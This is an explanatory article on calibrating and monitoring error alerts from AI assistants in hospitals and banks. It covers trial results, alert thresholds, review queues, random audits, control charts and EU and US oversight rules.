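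Most errors also don't cause a treatment failure within two weeks. In the 2025 study, doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without alerts, while 2% of patients in the trial's group without alerts had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused all of those failures, more than 95% of errors didn't lead to one. Preventing 13% of errors at random would therefore prevent at most two or three failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's margin of uncertainty. The better records are thus consistent with the unclear effect on patients.

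Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's account that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without treatment, so a better decision may make little difference to them. The benefits may be concentrated in a few patients. Njeri described a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would otherwise have sent home. A yellow alert about the baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to the heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Catching one such case could matter more than improving hundreds of notes, but it would hardly change the failure rate in a trial.

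Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts that the panel reviewed, which probably reduced the benefit too. The trial added no incentives to use the alerts. But low adherence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2025 study included intensive coaching and didn't find a clear difference in how patients felt either.

The trial may also have understated the effect of the alerts. It started four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same clinics and with about the same number of clinical officers, so many of the officers without alerts in the trial had probably just spent 11 weeks working with them. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, as the fall in initial red alerts suggests, the two groups would have differed less than if the officers without alerts had never used them.

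Clinicians with alerts made no more new diagnoses of high blood pressure than those without (4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5%) and were no more likely to start treatment. High blood pressure takes years to cause harm, but a longer follow-up wouldn't show a benefit from extra diagnoses or treatment, because neither increased. It might show other benefits, such as fewer complications from a condition that a clinician would otherwise have missed.

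Some improvements in care may make patients less satisfied in the short term. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients expect medicines whether or not they need them. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic could therefore make a patient more likely to seek care elsewhere.

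A trial limited to higher-risk patients, such as very sick infants, would be a more practical way to test whether the alerts prevent harm. If 10% of patients had a treatment failure instead of 2%, researchers would need only about a fifth as many patients to detect the same relative reduction in failures. Such a trial wouldn't show whether the alerts are worth the interruptions in routine visits, where most alerts occur.

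## How does the problem differ in finance?

The signals and the threshold arithmetic are the same in finance as in medicine, but they are harder to apply. The Kenyan researchers could count treatment failures within 14 days. A bank may not learn for months that its assistant gave wrong advice, and it may never learn that it cleared a money launderer. Some users also lie to the assistant, and staff often review alerts in a queue after the customer has gone.

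### What the assistants do

Some banks now offer assistants directly to customers. According to Blake (2026), in *Itaú Extends Generative AI to All Customers by End of 2026*, the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco launched one called ia.i to about 300,000 customers in July 2026 and plans to offer it to all its customers by the end of the year. The bank's software removes sensitive data before a question reaches the models, which come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Blake notes that Itaú hasn't disclosed what it does when ia.i gets a transaction instruction wrong.

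Visa has an assistant that gives financial advice inside banks' apps, using information from 257 billion card transactions a year (Adams, 2026, *Visa debuts AI-based financial advice*). The American bank Fifth Third has a simpler tool that helps customers find what they need in its app (Crosman, 2026, *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*). OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, a tool for investment bankers, in September 2026. It connects GPT-6 Astra to data from firms such as PitchBook (Lucy, 2026, *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*).

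Advisers and insurers can also use assistants to search their own files. Sánchez tested this task with invented finance and insurance documents. The table gives an example of an error in each kind of work.

| Task | Possible error | When the firm finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Quoting the wrong transfer fee | When a customer complains, if one does |
| Research for advisers and bankers | Misreading a company's debt | When someone checks the figure, or after an investment loses money |
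| Reviewing documents | Missing a mismatch between two accounts | At the next audit, if at all |
| Sorting fraud and money-laundering alerts | Clearing a criminal's payment | When a fraud victim complains; for money laundering, perhaps never |

### Many small errors and a few very large ones

The cost rule gives extreme thresholds when losses vary this much. Suppose a review costs $4 and catches half of the errors. If a wrong fee quote costs $10, a review is worthwhile only when the quote has more than an 80% chance of being wrong. If a mistaken transfer costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.016%. To show that errors were that rare, a bank would need to check about 18,700 transfers without finding a mistake, so it makes more sense to have a person confirm every large transfer.

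Small errors that recur are better fixed at their source than reviewed one by one. If the assistant quotes the same wrong fee 100 times a day, reviewing each answer costs $4 and saves at most $5. Correcting the fee in the document that the assistant searches fixes all the answers at once, so an alert to the operations team is more useful than 100 notices to reviewers.

In trading, confidence can also determine how much money is at stake. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, had open-weight models read news about large companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange, predict whether each share price would rise or fall, and state a confidence. Software then set the size of each bet in proportion to 2C − 1, where C is the confidence. A confidence of 0.9 gives a bet of 0.8 units. If such predictions are right only 55% of the time, the same formula gives 0.1 units for the true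 accuracy, so overconfidence makes the bet eight times too large.

A firm can shrink all its bets by the same factor to reach the level of risk it wants, but that factor suits only the confidence scores it was chosen for. When Singh and Rezaeimanesh used one set of scores with the factor chosen for another, the risk was up to 2.8 times the intended level. A firm that changes its model or recalibrates its scores therefore has to choose the factor again.

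### Late answers and changing markets

A bank needs past cases with known outcomes to test a money-laundering monitor. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* lists outcomes that banks use: whether someone escalated the case internally, whether the bank reported the client to the authorities, and whether it dropped the client. The paper warns that none of them is a gold standard. All three record what the bank decided, which may differ from whether a crime took place. A signal calibrated on these outcomes estimates how likely staff are to find a case suspicious, so it will miss the kinds of laundering that they tend to miss.

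By the time a firm learns whether an answer was correct, the market may have changed. The guarantee from Learn-then-Test holds only if new questions resemble the checked ones, and answers about mortgages from a year of low interest rates may not resemble those from a year of high ones. A firm can avoid some of the delay by immediately checking what it can, such as comparing a quoted fee with its price list instead of waiting for a complaint.

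Predictions are harder to monitor than facts. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was fairly well calibrated when it assigned events a low or moderate probability, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it assigned about 70% or more. All the models forecast economic events worse than political ones. Singh and Rezaeimanesh set their thresholds on news from 2021 and tested them on news from 2022 and 2023. The models' confidence did little to show which predictions to trust, perhaps because nobody can predict the next day's share prices well from headlines.

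### Users who try to deceive the system

A confidence signal estimates whether the answer fits the question, so a consistent lie can produce a confident answer. Suppose a fraudster tells a bank's assistant that a payment is for a house and gives a plausible address. Eight answers sampled from the assistant may all describe the payment as normal, and a second model given the same story will probably produce the same answer. To catch the lie, the bank needs outside evidence, such as a property register.

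Criminals can also learn where a threshold is. The Dutch paper gives the example of a rule that raises an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. A launderer can avoid it by making several smaller deposits, so banks also look for repeated deposits within a short time. A fraudster could similarly reword a request to an assistant until no alert appears. Software should therefore count a customer's repeated attempts together instead of judging each message alone.

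### The record of money-laundering alerts

Banks have long used software that raises alerts about suspicious payments, and most of the alerts are false. An analyst reviews each alert after the payment has gone through. If the analyst can't reasonably explain the payment, the bank reports it to a government unit. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, an undated white paper on Columbia University's website, puts the average share of false alerts at about 90% to 95%. In a doctoral thesis, Oztas (2024) puts it above 95% for systems that use fixed rules.

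These figures are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on a software vendor's site, attributes the 90% to 95% range to the accounting firm PwC, so several publications may be repeating one estimate. The figures also depend on what a bank counts as a real alert, since it rarely knows whether a crime took place. Still, they imply a positive predictive value of 5% to 10%, well below the 30% of the example hospital monitor.

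Penalties for missed reports help explain why banks accept so many false alerts. Suppose a review costs $30, analysts recognise half of the real cases, and a missed report costs the bank an average of $20,000 in fines and legal costs. The cost rule then sets the alert threshold at a 0.3% chance of wrongdoing. If the expected penalty doubles, the threshold falls to 0.15% and the bank raises more alerts.

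The bank's calculation may also leave out costs to customers. If each false alert causes a customer $70 worth of delay and trouble, counting that would raise the threshold to about 1%. An investigation can also uncover a missed report years later, while an unnecessary alert seldom gets anyone into trouble. Ignoring customers' costs and fearing blame for missed reports both push thresholds below the level that would be best for everyone.

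### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can remove many false alerts, but most published measurements don't come from a bank's daily work. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compared several methods on synthetic data. Fixed rules caught 78% of the suspicious cases, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were correct. A conventional machine-learning model that analyses links between accounts caught 71%, and 46% of its escalations were correct. A system that added a language model and a search for evidence caught 75%, and its published scores imply that about 53% of its escalations were correct.

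Most of the improvement over fixed rules was therefore possible without a language model. A language model alone did worse than the conventional models.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests a narrower task. Banks compare customers' names with government sanctions lists, and an analyst clears an alert if the birth dates conflict or the names are actually different. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 of them versions of people on the British and European Union lists. He compared three open-weight models, which judged the alerts under a written policy, with a simple rule that cleared customers only when the birth dates conflicted.

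| Who decides | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.6% |

Unlike the date rule, the models could clear innocent customers who had the same birth date as a listed person and a similar surname, which saved a lot of work. Gemma escalated 7 innocent customers instead of 298, but it also cleared 17 people who were on the lists, and each of those mistakes would breach sanctions.

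The safety result depended on a small error in the data. Huyut's original, preplanned analysis found that the models missed at most two percentage points more listed people than the rule did. But the software had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the lists, so the rule was right under the policy to clear them. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and the models no longer passed the test.

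Some of the mistakes would be easy to catch. One model cleared people even though its own assessment of the name and date called for escalation, and ordinary software can compare the decision with the assessment. Another treated small date differences as conflicts, which a fixed date check would prevent. Huyut recommends using the models only behind such a check and escalating every doubt about a name.

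The larger gap was in the name search, which runs before any model is involved. The search failed to raise an alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, mainly because it found only 69% of those whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling. A monitor of the model's decisions can't catch these errors, so a bank has to test the search separately.

### Confidence and abstention on financial questions

Models often ignore contradictions in the facts they receive. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gave six models American tax cases and allowed them to return no answer. It included 108 altered versions with an added contradiction, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models declined to answer only 0% to 15% of these versions. For 63% to 76%, they gave the same answer as for the original case, with no sign of a problem.

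When asked instead to check the facts, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Withholding the answer whenever this check found a contradiction lowered accuracy on the original cases by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. Looking for disagreement among three repeated answers caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, but the comparison is unfair to this method because most of the models ran with randomness switched off.

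The check's value depends on how common contradictions are. GPT-5 mini flagged 77% of the contradictory cases and 5.5% of the clean ones. If 2% of clients' files contained a contradiction, about 22% of its alerts would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80% of the contradictory cases and raised no false alarms on the 91 clean ones. Alerts about missing facts would be much less useful, because the check reported a missing fact in 80% of the clean cases across all six models.

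A model can also abstain without recognizing why a question can't be answered. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary facts from exam-style finance questions and replaced the expected answer with "none of the above". On the English questions, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B chose that option 89% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%, but identified the missing fact in only 21% of its explanations. Fin-R1-7B, a small model trained for finance, chose it 85% of the time and identified the missing fact in 43% of its explanations.

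The stated confidence of 96% probably refers to the chosen option, so it is fairer to compare it with 89% than with 21%. The 21% still matters because a client who hears only that the assistant can't answer doesn't know which fact to supply.

Repeated sampling has the same weakness in finance as in medicine. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three small open-weight models about 6,100 questions on company filings. Most of the questions require a calculation, such as a percentage change. When eight further samples all agreed with a model's answer, the answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. The most common mistake in these answers was using the right figures but doing the wrong calculation or making an arithmetic error.

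Among these unanimous answers, the best signal from token probabilities or the model's own verdict had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.70 to 0.77. Part of the probe's performance comes from superficial features of the text, since a probe on an untrained model reached 0.63 in a pilot. The probes also got worse when Wang trained them on one set of financial questions and tested them on another, so a bank would have to train one for each task.

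Models that review documents can have the opposite problem and flag everything. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) asked 14 models whether the financial statements of large American companies were consistent. The test used 43 unchanged sets of statements and 62 with one altered number. Seven models flagged every unchanged set, and two more flagged 41 of the 43. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors without a false alarm, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every set.

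The prompt probably caused much of this, because it told the models to check whether items added up to their totals, but the statements left out some items. For example, Cisco's visible current assets came to $18.2 billion while the stated total was $35.0 billion, and GPT-4.1 reported an error. Panda warns against using the results to rank models. Odd decimals in the altered numbers also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which caught 79% when Panda rounded those numbers like the others. Any firm that uses such a checker should first run it on documents known to be correct.

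### What happens when the review queue doubles

Suppose a bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and the monitor flags 3% of them. At four minutes each, the 300 reviews take 20 hours. The bank has four reviewers who each have six hours a day for this work, or 24 hours in total, so they finish each day's reviews with four hours to spare.

The bank then lowers the chance of error at which the monitor flags an answer, and the monitor flags 6% of answers. At the old pace, the 600 daily reviews would take 40 hours, but the reviewers can complete only 360 a day, so the backlog grows by 240 cases a day. After five days, it reaches 1,200 cases, and a new case waits more than three working days if the reviewers take cases in order of arrival. By the end of the second week, the wait is almost seven working days. To keep up, the reviewers would have to cut their time per case to 2.4 minutes.

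To see the effect on errors, suppose 90 of the original 300 flagged answers and 40 of the additional 300 are wrong. Reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see if they have four minutes, but only 50% if they have 2.4 minutes.

| Flag rate and approach | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Errors corrected a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, all reviewed | 300 | 4 | 72 |
| 6%, in order of arrival | 360 | 4 | 62, with growing delays |
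| 6%, all reviewed quickly | 600 | 2.4 | 65 |
| 6%, most doubtful first | 360 | 4 | 78 |

Doubling the flags therefore reduces the number of corrected errors unless reviewers start with the most doubtful answers. Reviewing faster would be worthwhile only if they still corrected more than about 55% of the errors they saw. Alert fatigue could lower that rate further, because a smaller share of the flags now point to actual errors.

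If reviewers start with the most doubtful answers, 240 flagged answers a day get no review, which a bank may find hard to justify if one of them causes a large loss. The bank can instead rank cases by the chance of an error multiplied by the money at stake, so that a doubtful fee quote doesn't delay the review of a doubtful transfer. A delay in review keeps the customer waiting if the bank holds the answer or payment, and gives a criminal three more days to move the money if the payment has already gone through.

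How well the answers are ranked matters a lot when review time is limited. If reviewers had time to check 20% of the answers from one of Wang's models, a random selection would catch 20% of the errors. Ranking by the model's own verdict caught 37%, and ranking by the probe caught 45%. For another model, the probe did no better than a combination of cheaper signals, so a bank should compare the options before it pays to run its own model.

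### Should customers see the assistant's doubt?

The main argument for showing customers a warning is that a firm has a duty to communicate clearly. If the bank's software estimates a 30% chance that its answer about an early-repayment charge is wrong, presenting that answer as settled could mislead a customer who is about to repay a loan. A warning gives the customer a chance to call the bank first. Being open about uncertainty might also increase trust in banks' chatbots, which Crosman (2026) describes as low in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?*, although frequent warnings could reduce it further.

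Showing warnings to customers could mislead them, because most can't check the answer and may trust it too much when no warning appears. In the income experiment described earlier, people who saw a model's confidence accepted more of the errors it made with high confidence. A bank could also use warnings to shift responsibility to customers for answers it should have checked itself. And in fraud screening, a visible warning would show a criminal which version of a story the software accepts.

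Showing customers a percentage seems the worst choice, since many models' percentages are wrong and a customer has little use for the number. A specific message is easier to defend, such as "This charge depends on your contract date. Please confirm it with us before you repay." When an error would be expensive, the bank should hold the answer until an employee has checked it. It should also avoid putting green ticks or similar signs of approval on the answers that pass, because some of those answers will be wrong too.

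## What must a deployer keep checking after launch?

Even if a hospital sets its threshold carefully, the monitor will probably get worse if the hospital then leaves it alone. The confidence signal depends on the model, the prompt, the documents the assistant searches and the questions people ask, and all of these change over time.

### Why a monitor gets worse

A model update can change what a confidence score means. In the earlier example, the hospital withheld dosing answers with a confidence below 0.80. Suppose the supplier updates the model so that its answers are as accurate as before, but its confidence in each one is 0.10 higher, up to a maximum of 1. The hospital's threshold of 0.80 would then withhold only the answers that scored below 0.70 before the update.

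| Per 1,000 answers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 100 |
| Alerts on wrong answers | 30 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 18% |
| Wrong answers without an alert | 20 | 32 |

Now 60% more wrong answers reach the pharmacists, even though the monitor seems to have improved because it raises half as many alerts and a larger share of them are right.

Deployers can't always tell when a vendor changes a model's parameters, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues note in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025). Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, avoids this problem by running an open-weight model on its own server. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the hospital handles updates. Staff first test a new model on medical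 examination questions and a set of internal tasks. Selected doctors then use it in their real work for a fixed period, and the hospital decides from their feedback whether to release it to everyone. The hospital also records which version of the model produced each response.

A hospital that rents a model can do part of this by running the same few hundred questions with checked answers through it every week. A few changed answers could be due to chance, but a clear shift in accuracy or average confidence is a good reason to test the threshold again.

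The hospital's own edits can also weaken a monitor. If someone replaces the dosing guide with a shorter version that leaves out kidney impairment, a source check will stop catching the enoxaparin mistake. Rewording a prompt can change a model's stated confidence. After a major edit, the hospital may need a new set of checked answers, which takes a lot of staff time.

The people using an assistant also change. Saint-Luc tested its assistant with 28 senior doctors and then opened it to doctors, nurses and students across the hospital. Questions about possible diagnoses made up 25% of conversations in the pilot, while the nearest category in routine use, clinical decision support, made up 11%. Searches for specific information rose from 29% to 37%. A threshold chosen from the pilot's answers would have suited a different mix of questions from the one in routine use.

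### Auditing answers that raised no alert

Staff who review only the alerts can't count the errors the monitor misses. After the update in the example, they would find 18 errors instead of 30 and might conclude that the assistant had improved.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend a two-tier system in which software screens outputs often and cheaply, and people review the cases it flags. This saves a lot of work, but if the software misses a certain kind of error, the reviewers never get a chance to find it.

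The remedy is to check a random sample of the answers that raised no alert. The monitor in the first example raises 135 alerts per 1,000 answers. With 1,000 answers a day, about 26,000 answers a month have no alert. Suppose a pharmacist checks 200 of these, chosen at random, and finds no errors. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the true error rate:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Here n is the number of audited answers, none of which was wrong. For 200 answers, the limit is 1.5%. If the true error rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no errors. The rule assigns each answer a probability p of being wrong, so the chance of finding no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

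An audit that finds no errors can therefore still leave many undetected. At an error rate of 1.5%, the month's unflagged answers would contain almost 390 errors. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%, the hospital would need to check 3,000 answers and find no errors.

If an audit does find errors, the deployer can use them to estimate what share of all errors the monitor catches. Suppose 2 of the 200 answers are wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, so about 9 of each day's 865 unflagged answers are probably wrong. The monitor flags 40 real errors a day, so it seems to catch about 82% of all errors. But the upper limit for two errors in 200 is about 3.1%, or 27 missed errors a day. At that rate, the monitor would catch only about 60%.

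At five minutes per answer, this audit takes about 17 hours a month. The results also depend on how many errors the auditors notice. If they notice only half, the limit after an audit that finds no errors is about 3% instead of 1.5%. The hospital can ask auditors to work out their own answer before they read the assistant's, and can mix in answers it knows are wrong to measure how many they miss.

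Twelve monthly audits with no errors would lower the limit to about 0.13%, but only if the error rate stayed the same throughout. After a model update, the hospital should start counting again.

### Figures to track

| Figure | How to calculate it | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | Alerts divided by answers | A model update, new kinds of question or a fault in the monitor |
| Positive predictive value | Real errors divided by reviewed alerts | A fall can mean a better assistant or a worse signal |
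| Override rate | Dismissed alerts divided by all alerts | A rise can mean more false alarms or more alert fatigue |
| Audited error rate | Errors divided by audited answers without an alert | A rise can mean a worse assistant or a monitor that misses more |
| Calibration by group | Average confidence compared with accuracy, for each patient or customer group | A growing gap can mean that the threshold no longer suits that group |

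None of these figures is enough by itself. For example, staff need the audited error rate to tell why the positive predictive value has fallen.

To measure calibration, the hospital has to combine reviewed alerts with audited answers, because alerts cover only low-confidence answers. If it reviews every alert and audits 200 of the 26,000 other answers, each audited answer should count 130 times as much as a reviewed alert. Small groups will have few audited answers, so the hospital may need to sample more answers from those groups.

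In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly recommends tracking how often a system abstains and how well calibrated it is for each patient group. Kelly's example of a breach is a statistically significant rise in calibration error above the level measured at launch. Many of these measures have no accepted threshold, so hospitals have to agree locally on what counts as a breach.

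Fewer edits or overrides don't prove that the answers are better. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which trainee doctors edited AI-written summaries less than doctor-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The Kenyan clinics' "left in red" rate had a similar weakness, because clinicians could lower it by writing longer notes.

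Usage is also a poor measure of accuracy. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that doctors used AI-generated text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges. This suggests they found the text useful, but they could have missed errors in it.

### A simple control chart

A control chart helps staff tell a real change from ordinary variation. They plot a figure every day and draw a line at its usual level, with a limit above and below:

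limits = p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) / n)

Here p̄ is the usual alert rate and n is the number of answers per day. If p̄ is 13.5% and n is 1,000, the limits are 10.3% and 16.7%. If nothing has changed, the daily alert rate falls outside these limits by chance only about once a year.

The lower limit matters as much as the upper one. In the model-update example, the alert rate fell from 20% to 10%. With 1,000 answers a day, the lower limit would have been 16.2%, so the chart would have shown the change on the first day. Smaller changes may stay within the limits, so many teams also investigate when the rate stays on the same side of its usual level for about eight days in a row.

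The formula assumes that answers are independent and that every day is similar. At Saint-Luc, 89% of conversations took place on weekdays, so a hospital like it should probably chart weekdays and weekends separately. If the alert rate naturally varies more than the formula allows, staff can set the limits from the variation during a stable month.

A chart of audited errors reacts much more slowly. If the usual error rate is 1% and staff audit 200 answers a month, the count exceeds the upper limit only when they find at least seven errors. Even if the true error rate doubled to 2%, they would find that many in only about one month in nine. The alert rate can give an early warning, but staff need the audit to find out whether more wrong answers are getting through.

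### Evidence from hospitals

Voluntary feedback can't replace an audit, because most users don't give any. Clinicians at Saint-Luc can rate each of the assistant's responses, choose a reason and add a comment. During the one-month pilot, they rated 47 of 815 responses (5.8%). In the first five months of routine use, 1,028 people sent the assistant 20,225 messages but left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of responses.

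Of those ratings, 100 were negative. If 5% of the responses were wrong, there would have been about 1,000 errors, so the negative ratings could have covered at most a tenth of them. Some ratings in the pilot were also hard to interpret. One doctor rated a response positively but commented that it hadn't accurately reproduced a surgical plan. Another reported a statement about palliative care as invented because it wasn't in the patient's notes, but added that it was true.

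Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot's volunteers were unusually engaged and may have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. They conclude that hospitals may need to check random samples of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers.

In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues tried automated checking on Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' electronic records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers collected 706 summaries from a seven-hospital health system and built a detector that splits each summary into single facts and looks for invented ones. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

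Yesil Science describes this as nearly one in eight facts being fabricated, but the detector can make mistakes. In a test, it disagreed with doctors on about 3% of 295 facts from five summaries. The true rate would be about 9% if every disagreement were a false flag and about 15% if every one were a missed error. Five summaries are too few to rule out a wider range.

The tool also used only 5.8% of each patient's available notes on average. Hospital notes repeat a lot of information, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but the detector can't reveal omissions.

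When the tool generated a summary again, the new version had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A hospital therefore has to save the exact text the clinician received, because an auditor who runs the request again may check a different summary.

### Monitoring tasks or capabilities

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and its staff may not have time to audit each one separately. Kellogg and colleagues argue that monitoring each task separately is impractical for such models and can miss problems that the tasks share. They propose grouping tasks by the capability they rely on, such as summarising or translating.

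They argue that a conventional sepsis model can be expected to perform worse as patients change, because it learns one task from a particular set of patients. A general language model wasn't trained for any one hospital task or population, so the same decline isn't inevitable. It can still get worse for other reasons, such as outdated knowledge or changes to its prompts.

In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each task, but the pattern becomes clear only when they combine the reports. The model leaves things out when the input is too long, so shortening the input fixes all three tasks.

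Combining reports across tasks can make an increase easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose three tasks usually have four reports each a month, and one month each has eight. For a single task, eight or more reports would happen by chance about 5% of the time. For all three together, 24 or more would happen only about 0.15% of the time.

The main objection to combining tasks is that it can hide a problem. If reports double for discharge instructions but not for the other two tasks, the total rises from 12 to 16. A total that high would happen by chance about 16% of the time, so staff might ignore it. Calibration also varies with the type of question, so a threshold that works for summaries may not work for doses.

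Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight. They also note that researchers haven't yet agreed on a full list of capabilities, and that any model used to judge outputs needs checking too. A reasonable compromise is to combine reports across tasks to look for shared causes, but audit tasks such as dosing separately, because a single error there can do serious harm.

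### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main monitoring duties for deployers, which cover high-risk AI systems, don't apply yet. A regulation signed on 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. For AI in products covered by Annex I, including many medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

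Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An assistant that a hospital launches now may not stay exempt, because replacing its underlying model might count as a significant change.

Deployers already have a duty to support AI literacy, which means taking measures to help their staff understand AI, although they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. Other laws apply too. Saint-Luc notified Belgium's medicines agency of its assistant as an in-house medical device and assessed the assistant's effects on data protection before launch.

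The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers of high-risk systems will have to do:

- Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use.
- Inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if they have reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
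- Report serious incidents immediately.
- Keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following EU financial rules on internal governance. They must keep the logs with the records those rules already require.

Under Article 26, what a deployer must monitor depends largely on the provider's instructions, so a hospital should check before buying an assistant whether those instructions cover missed errors. The article doesn't require a confidence score, an alert threshold or a random audit. Providers must have their own plan for monitoring systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for these plans.

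The rules for medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's wider plan for device law, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. If the Commission's proposal becomes law in this form, Article 26 may never apply to many hospital assistants.

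### American rules and banking guidance

In the United States, the obligations attached to a hospital's AI assistant depend partly on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes from that category some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. An assistant that cites the dosing guide fits this exclusion more easily than one that gives only a dose. Software that analyses medical images, such as the brain-scan product described earlier, doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

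The exclusion doesn't require a hospital to monitor the software. If a product is a device, federal rules require hospitals to report deaths it may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers have wider reporting duties. Neither the exclusion nor these rules require a confidence score for each answer.

In joint guidance issued in 2011 on the risks of using models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to keep monitoring models after launch and to compare the models' outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance predates AI assistants and doesn't require a confidence score for each answer. A bank should ask its supervisor which guidance now applies to its assistant.

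### Stored alerts as evidence

Stored alerts could help show when a deployer had reason to think its assistant was unsafe. Under Article 26, a deployer with such a reason will have to inform the authorities and suspend use. If a hospital's log contained 30 confirmed dosing errors of the same kind and nobody had acted on them, the hospital would struggle to argue that it had no reason for concern.

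A single low-confidence alert is much weaker evidence, because most of the example monitor's alerts are false alarms. Article 26 doesn't specify how a court should treat such an alert in a lawsuit over an injured patient or a customer's loss.

The log can also help a deployer show that it acted responsibly. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove human oversight. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name, what they have authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. IAPP adds that many companies have record-keeping rules but can't show that these cover a particular AI system.

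A deployer that stores fewer alerts, or computes no confidence signal, to avoid creating evidence that could be used later would be less able to find errors or defend its decisions. It may also not have a choice. For AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can copy records during an inspection and order a company to keep data the office needs to assess compliance.

The six-month minimum may also be too short. A bank may discover that its assistant gave a customer wrong advice a year earlier, and it will need the original record to find out why. Each record should include the question, the exact answer, the signal and threshold, the versions of the model, prompt and documents, and what the user did after any alert. These records contain sensitive personal details, so the deployer also has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.
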